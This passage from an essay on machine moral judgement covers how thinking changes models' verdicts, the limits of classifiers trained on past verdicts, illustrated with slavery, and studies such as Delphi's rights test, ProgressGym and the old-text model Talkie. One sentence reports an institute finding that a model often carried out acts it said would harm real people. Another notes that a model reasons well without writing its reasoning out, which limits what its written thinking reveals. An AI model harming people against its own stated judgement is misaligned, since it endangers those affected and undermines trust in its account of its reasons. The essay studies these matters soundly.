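Thinking changed few verdicts. The models also had to name the moral theory behind each verdict, such as utilitarianism, and this label changed more often than the verdict did. One would expect the opposite if the models used the theory to reach the verdict. Instead, they seem to have often reached the same verdict with or without thinking and then described it differently.

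The models are hard to compare because they did very different amounts of thinking, as the last column shows. Claude's 1% may be weak evidence about the effect of thinking, because 33 tokens is only a sentence or two. Qwen wrote 80 times as much and changed its verdict most often, but GPT-5.5 changed more verdicts than Gemini with far less thinking, so the amount of thinking can't fully explain the differences.

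Thinking seemed to matter more on the 21 scenarios that divided the models when they answered instantly, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, an average of 5.4 agreed on these scenarios without thinking and 6.7 agreed with it. Agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. On four of the 79 scenarios where the models had been unanimous, one model disagreed with the others after thinking.

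Part of this pattern would appear even if thinking did nothing. Madur chose the 21 scenarios because the models disagreed on them in the first set of answers. If some of that disagreement was chance, a second set of answers would show less of it. Any change in agreement on the unanimous scenarios had to be a decrease. Verdicts varied little between repeated runs, so chance may not explain all of the change. But Madur warns that the result would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

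Thinking also made some models more even-handed. Ten of the cases came in three versions that differed only in a detail such as someone's nationality or religion. DeepSeek's verdict depended on the detail in three of the ten cases without thinking and in one with it. For GPT-5.5 and Qwen the number fell from two to one, and for Claude and Gemini it stayed at one. The differences are one or two cases per model, but no model became less even-handed with thinking.

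The study has no human verdicts, so it can't show whether the models' revised answers were better than their first ones. Five models can converge on a wrong answer. Many of the scenarios are famous, so the models had probably already learned the usual answers. Thinking might make more difference in unfamiliar cases, but Madur's set has few of them.

A model's written thinking, which MoReBench graded, can also leave out some of its reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models get better at this, turning off their written thinking will remove less of their reasoning, and we will learn less from a comparison like Madur's about what reasons contribute.

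A model may correctly judge that an act is wrong and still do it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) is the UK AI Security Institute's October follow-up to an incident in one of its tests. It found that the model often went ahead with an act even where it said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

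## Can a model trained on past judgements correct them?

A model that learned people's verdicts and the reasons behind them, and acted on both, would still share people's mistakes. Whole societies have been wrong, most obviously about slavery, and a classifier that predicted their verdicts perfectly would have been wrong too. Many critics therefore deny that predicting verdicts, however accurately, amounts to moral evaluation.

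### A classifier from the year 378

Every large civilisation on record practised slavery, as Nielsen (2026) recounts in *The Unimagined Good*, an essay on where new moral ideas come from. In 379 CE Gregory, bishop of Nyssa in what is now Turkey, preached a sermon containing the first known outright condemnation of slavery. Suppose somebody had collected moral verdicts in Nyssa a year earlier. The verdicts below are invented, but they broadly fit Roman law at the time.

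| Described action | Verdict in 378 |
|---|---|
| Buying a slave at the market | not wrong |
| Kidnapping a free man and selling him as a slave | wrong |
| Hiding a runaway slave from his owner | wrong |
| Freeing a slave after long service | not wrong |
| Killing a slave for amusement | wrong |

A network trained on thousands of verdicts from a town that accepted slavery would put the probability that buying a slave is wrong near 0, and that answer would score as correct on held-out verdicts from the same town.

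The verdict on kidnapping is the one most likely to count against the slave market. A kidnapped man loses his freedom, and so did the woman on sale at the market, or her parents before her. Someone who noticed this might wonder why people condemned only the kidnapping. But training does not push a network towards that question, because the network can fit both labels, and so lower its error, by treating being born free as morally relevant. The two verdicts conflict only for someone who already doubts that birth should matter.

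If Gregory had been one of 1,000 labellers and the only one to condemn owning slaves, the model's best output would be 0.001, which is below any threshold that a developer would plausibly choose. If the developers kept only the majority's verdict, the training data would not include his answer at all.

The classifier's output depends heavily on whom the developers ask. If a quarter of the labellers had been slaves who condemned slavery, the output would have been about 0.25, enough to block the purchase of a slave at a cautious threshold such as 0.2. So a fairer sample could have produced a warning. But slaves left few writings, and *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, cautions that the written record is a biased sample of how people behaved.

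### From "is" to "ought"

One form of the objection is logical. "People judge that buying slaves is acceptable" describes people, while "buying slaves is acceptable" evaluates an action. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue that no valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a moral conclusion, and that a system that takes its values from observed behaviour ignores this gap.

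A developer could bridge the gap by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values, whatever those values are. Kim and colleagues accept that this would make the argument valid, but they ask what could justify the premise. The classifier from Nyssa does everything the premise requires. They don't think choosing better labellers would help either. Studies have found that professional ethicists' verdicts are also open to bias, and to pick out the unbiased verdicts, a developer would need a standard that did not come from the labels.

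They propose that people choose principles they can defend independently and write them in formal logic. The system then derives a "test proposition" from these principles and a proposed action. This is a factual claim that must be true if the action is to be permissible, and machine learning only has to establish whether it is true. If the action is buying a slave, a principle about respecting autonomy might yield the proposition that the person being sold has agreed to the sale. A network could learn to check this proposition from the records of people who approved of slavery.

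The logical point is correct, but it rules out less than it seems to. If ten doctors call a mole malignant, their opinion is good evidence that it is, though not proof. Moral verdicts could be evidence in the same way, provided that people are usually right. But a biopsy can show whether the doctors were right, and nothing comparable exists for moral verdicts. Kim and colleagues' remedy also leaves the hardest part to whoever chooses the principles, who in 378 might have chosen Aristotle's principle that some people are slaves by nature.

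### Averages in place of arguments

Another objection is that combining many people's verdicts can amplify the errors they share. Averaging is a good way to remove errors that people make independently. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of being right about a question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a shared upbringing lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time, and asking more people will make a wrong majority even more likely.

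In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object to averaging because they see ethics as something people continually form through debate and through dissent from accepted norms. An average of existing verdicts records only where a debate stood when the labels were collected, so it cannot replace that process.

They also reject the defence that Delphi only describes what people think. A survey might report that 70% of people disapprove of an action, but Delphi returns "it's wrong", and giving that verdict is already prescriptive. If people come to rely on these verdicts, they may stop contesting the norms behind them.

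Defenders can fairly reply that developers can retrain a classifier whenever opinion changes, and that its published probabilities could inform a debate by showing where people disagree. But in both cases people have to correct the judgements before the classifier's output changes. A Nyssan classifier retrained every decade would have classed slavery as wrong only after most of its labellers did, some fourteen centuries after Gregory's sermon.

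### Adam's app

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, mentions slavery as a reason not to equate ethics with majority belief, but his main objection would apply even to a classifier that was always right. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, the father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live another decade with a reduced quality of life. Adam consults an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that accurately predicts what a panel of experts would advise. Adam follows its advice and sleeps easily.

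Sparrow thinks Adam has hardly made a moral decision. Using an app to work out the interest on a mortgage wouldn't be shallow, because anybody could do that sum for him. But Adam's dilemma is essentially his own, and if he later regrets his choice, he can't console himself that he took the best advice available. Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow adds that the force of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it. Somebody who has had to make a similar decision about a parent can help Adam in a way an app can't.

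This is a good reason not to hand one's own dilemmas to a classifier, but a weaker reason not to use one to stop a software agent from deleting a stranger's files, where nobody is looking for wisdom. It also concerns whom we should listen to, which is a separate matter from who is right. A former slave's testimony might move an audience that would ignore a classifier's score of 0.97, but slavery is equally wrong whoever points it out. Gregory was a bishop and could learn from the many slaves in his household, yet according to Nielsen almost everyone ignored him.

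### Working from both ends

Defenders of learned moral evaluation can reply that moral philosophers also start from people's judgements. Jiang and colleagues based Delphi on John Rawls's idea of looking for patterns in those judgements, and they point out that he later amended it to let principles correct widespread prejudices. In the amended version, ethics has to "work from both ends", roughly as follows.

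1. Collect people's considered judgements about particular cases.
2. Find general principles that would explain most of them.
3. Where a principle conflicts with a judgement, revise whichever seems less secure.
4. Repeat until the principles and judgements fit together, a state that Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi works only from judgements, not from principles. It learns patterns in the judgements, but nothing in its training lets a principle overturn a label. Crowdworkers' quick verdicts are also not quite what Rawls meant by considered judgements, which are made in conditions that favour good judgement. He excluded the judgements of people who are upset or who stand to gain from the answer. Excluding people who stood to gain would have removed every slave owner's verdict on slavery, which alone might have changed the labels in Nyssa considerably.

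A society could correct itself at the third step, but the procedure doesn't determine which way the revision goes. Suppose 5 verdicts in a collection suggest the principle that nobody may own another person, and 50 others, about markets, inheritances and runaways, take slavery for granted. A program that changes as few verdicts as possible will keep the 50 and add an exception to the principle. The hybrid version of Delphi, which keeps whichever set of verdicts has the highest total score, would tend to do the same unless somebody gave the principle a very large weight. Aristotle's theory of natural slaves was such an exception, and it made the accepted verdicts more coherent.

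### Old premises and new conclusions

A more hopeful reply is that people in the past held principles that implied their own practices were wrong. Nielsen writes that anyone who values individual freedom and equality is immediately committed to abolition, and he describes the early history of the United States as partly a desperate attempt to evade that conclusion. A model trained on American writing from 1790 would have had many statements of the value of freedom and equality in its training data.

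Gregory also argued from premises his congregation accepted: human beings are made in the likeness of God, and God, who freed them from sin, does not enslave what is free. He concluded that anyone who buys a person claims a power greater than God's. Even Aristotle's *Politics* mentions people who thought slavery unjust because it rested only on convention and force. The pretraining text for a Nyssan classifier would therefore have included grounds for condemning slavery, even if the labels did not.

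But most people who had the same materials failed to draw the conclusion. Seneca argued that masters should treat slaves humanely, as fellow human beings, but he did not question the institution. Augustine, who shared Gregory's scripture and wrote a generation later, treated slavery as a consequence of sin and part of the divine order. A network trained to predict what people in that society would write next would probably have predicted views like Augustine's more often than views like Gregory's.

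Nielsen's own account of moral discovery is less favourable to classifiers than the remark about freedom and equality suggests. Nielsen thinks Gregory found a new way of seeing human beings, a "moral primitive" on which others could build, rather than selecting the correct view of slavery from those available. Later thinkers kept his conclusion but found different premises for it. Nielsen also thinks such discoveries tend to come from long, close contact with a problem. Before Gregory wrote his sermon, his sister Macrina had persuaded their mother to give up her rank and live with the household's slaves as equals. A classifier, by contrast, has only descriptions to work from. Nielsen writes that only human beings have moral imagination, but expects artificial general intelligence to change that.

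Whether a model could have anticipated Gregory depends on how much of his argument was new. If his conclusion followed from what everybody already believed, a model good at drawing out consequences could have reached it. If he needed a premise that nobody had thought of, the labels could not have contained it. His argument probably falls between these two cases, because its premises were familiar but hardly anyone had thought to apply them to the slave market.

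It is also hard to tell a correction from a mistake without hindsight. Nielsen counts Aristotle's defence of slavery as a moral invention too. People still disagree about a more recent case, giving a kidney to a stranger, which was widely regarded as suspect or even repugnant around 1970. In 2003 the businessman Zell Kravinsky gave one away after reading that donors had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of dying. He argued that refusing would mean valuing his own life at 4,000 times a stranger's. Thousands of people have since made such donations, but others still think they are misguided. If a classifier trained on verdicts from 1970 had classified the donation as acceptable, its developers would have had no agreed way to decide whether it had corrected its labels or made a mistake.

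### Delphi's human-rights test

Developers can correct a model themselves by adding principles or better examples. To measure the effect of doing so, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 statements of rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted a failure whenever the model disagreed with a statement. They then repeated the test with "should have" in place of "have", and ran both versions of the test on a second model, Delphi+, which they had trained on additional corrections.

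| Model | Failures with "have the right" | Failures with "should have the right" |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 1.3% (about 105 statements) | 0.2% (about 16) |
| Delphi+ | 0.7% (about 57) | 0.1% (about 8) |

Delphi failed most often, 6.07% of the time, on statements about social and economic status, including those about poor and homeless people. It did not fail on any statement about gender or sexual orientation.

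Jiang and colleagues take the fall from 1.3% to 0.2% as a sign that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices, which would support the idea that verdicts contain the means to correct themselves. Another explanation is that the first version of the test is ambiguous. The statement that people from North Korea "have the right to" do something can be read as a claim about North Korean law, in which case disagreeing may be accurate. The word "should" in the second version rules out this reading. The difference in results may therefore be due as much to the difference between the rights people have and the rights they should have as to prejudice.

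The expected answer in the test is also always yes, so a program that agreed with everything would have an error rate of 0%. A harder version would include false claims about rights, such as "rich people should have the right to own poor people".

About three quarters of the queries used to collect the corrections concerned gender, race or some other identity. The researchers chose queries to fill gaps in the original data, and at least three annotators judged each one. The improvement shows that people who already reject a prejudice can use training to remove much of it from a model. In Nyssa, nobody would have thought to collect such corrections, and there was no declaration of rights to test a model against.

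*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* did without human correction. It ran the rights test on four open models. On average, the pretrained models failed on 11.97% of statements and their chatbot versions on 9.85%. When the pretrained models instead settled on answers that fit together, failures fell to 4.1%. This looks like a mechanical form of reflective equilibrium, in which a model revises its prejudiced exceptions to fit the many other statements it accepts.

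The result is encouraging, but coherence had two advantages here that it would not have had in 378. First, the right answer was always yes, so any method that makes answers more alike would tend to raise the score. Second, the models had pretrained on modern text, in which equal rights are the prevailing view and exceptions to them are unusual, whereas Gregory's view was unusual in his own time.

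### Models trained on old text

A direct test would train a model on verdicts from one period and check it against verdicts from a later one. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of such tests, from text dating from 1221 to 2022. For each of nine centuries, they further trained versions of the language model Llama 3 on that century's writing to stand in for the people of the time. They then trained another model on these stand-ins' preferences, one century after another, and compared its values with the stand-ins' values on 19 measures.

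In the task most relevant here, a model scored higher the closer it came to the values of later centuries. Some models learned each century's preferences in turn. Others extended the trend, so that if support for one answer had risen from 20% to 40% over a century, the model might train towards 60%. Extending the trend raised the best score from 23.3 to 29.5 with one training method, but slightly lowered it from 31.7 to 31.3 with another. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

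The stand-ins are a weak point. Llama 3 was trained on text about the abolition of slavery before it was trained on any medieval text, so the stand-ins contained some information about later periods from the start. The researchers also found that the stand-ins reflected historical trends only to a limited extent. A deeper problem is that the scoring treats whatever people valued later as progress, so a model that correctly predicted a century of growing cruelty would score well. Extrapolation may predict people's future verdicts, but Kim and colleagues would object to it for the same reason they object to copying present ones.

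Researchers have to train a model from scratch on old text to keep later ideas out of it. The largest such model in English is probably Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1930 text. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used Talkie to study how talking to such a model changes people's opinion of the past. They needed to know what moral views it expressed, so they had Talkie and GPT-5.5 complete 12 sentences adapted from old opinion surveys, on subjects such as the death penalty, contraception and married women's work.

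The two models gave opposite answers on 10 of the 12. In Talkie's output, hitting a misbehaving child was justifiable, and interracial marriage was unsuccessful because racial differences were hostile to harmony. Yet text from before 1930 includes the Declaration of Independence and many arguments about equality before the law, so Talkie's answers were typical of its period even though the premises that later generations used against such views were available.

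*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports something similar for models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question", the smaller of two models continued with the hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The researchers had named the topic in the prompt, so this doesn't show how often the model would produce such text.

Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested subjects, so the 10 out of 12 can't be used to estimate how far moral opinion has moved in general. GPT-5.5 often gave answers that took no side until they restricted its answers. Talkie's verdicts also may not reflect what people thought in 1930. They matched the majority in the oldest available surveys on only five of the eight questions the researchers compared, though those surveys came later than its training text.

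More importantly, Talkie only completed sentences. Nobody asked it to reconcile what it wrote about interracial marriage with a belief in equality. A person of the time might also have given the conventional answer at first and a different one after an argument. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained on a period's text reproduces many of that period's verdicts by default, but not whether it could correct them by reasoning.

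*Introducing talkie*, the model's announcement, suggests testing whether models of this kind can arrive at inventions that came after their training text, such as the helicopter. A moral version of the test could train a model on text from before the organised movement against slavery, leaving out Gregory's sermon and other early protests. Researchers would ask the model why kidnapping a free man is wrong if buying a slave is not, and see whether it revised either verdict. They would also need to ask about practices that people accepted then and still accept, such as hiring a servant for wages, because a model that condemned those too would only be rejecting convention.

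Talkie would not work for this test because its training text includes the abolition of slavery and it follows instructions poorly. When Yakura and colleagues told it to avoid circular reasoning, it copied words from the instruction into its answers and kept reasoning circularly. A model trained only on text from before 1700 would have much less to learn from and would probably reason even worse.
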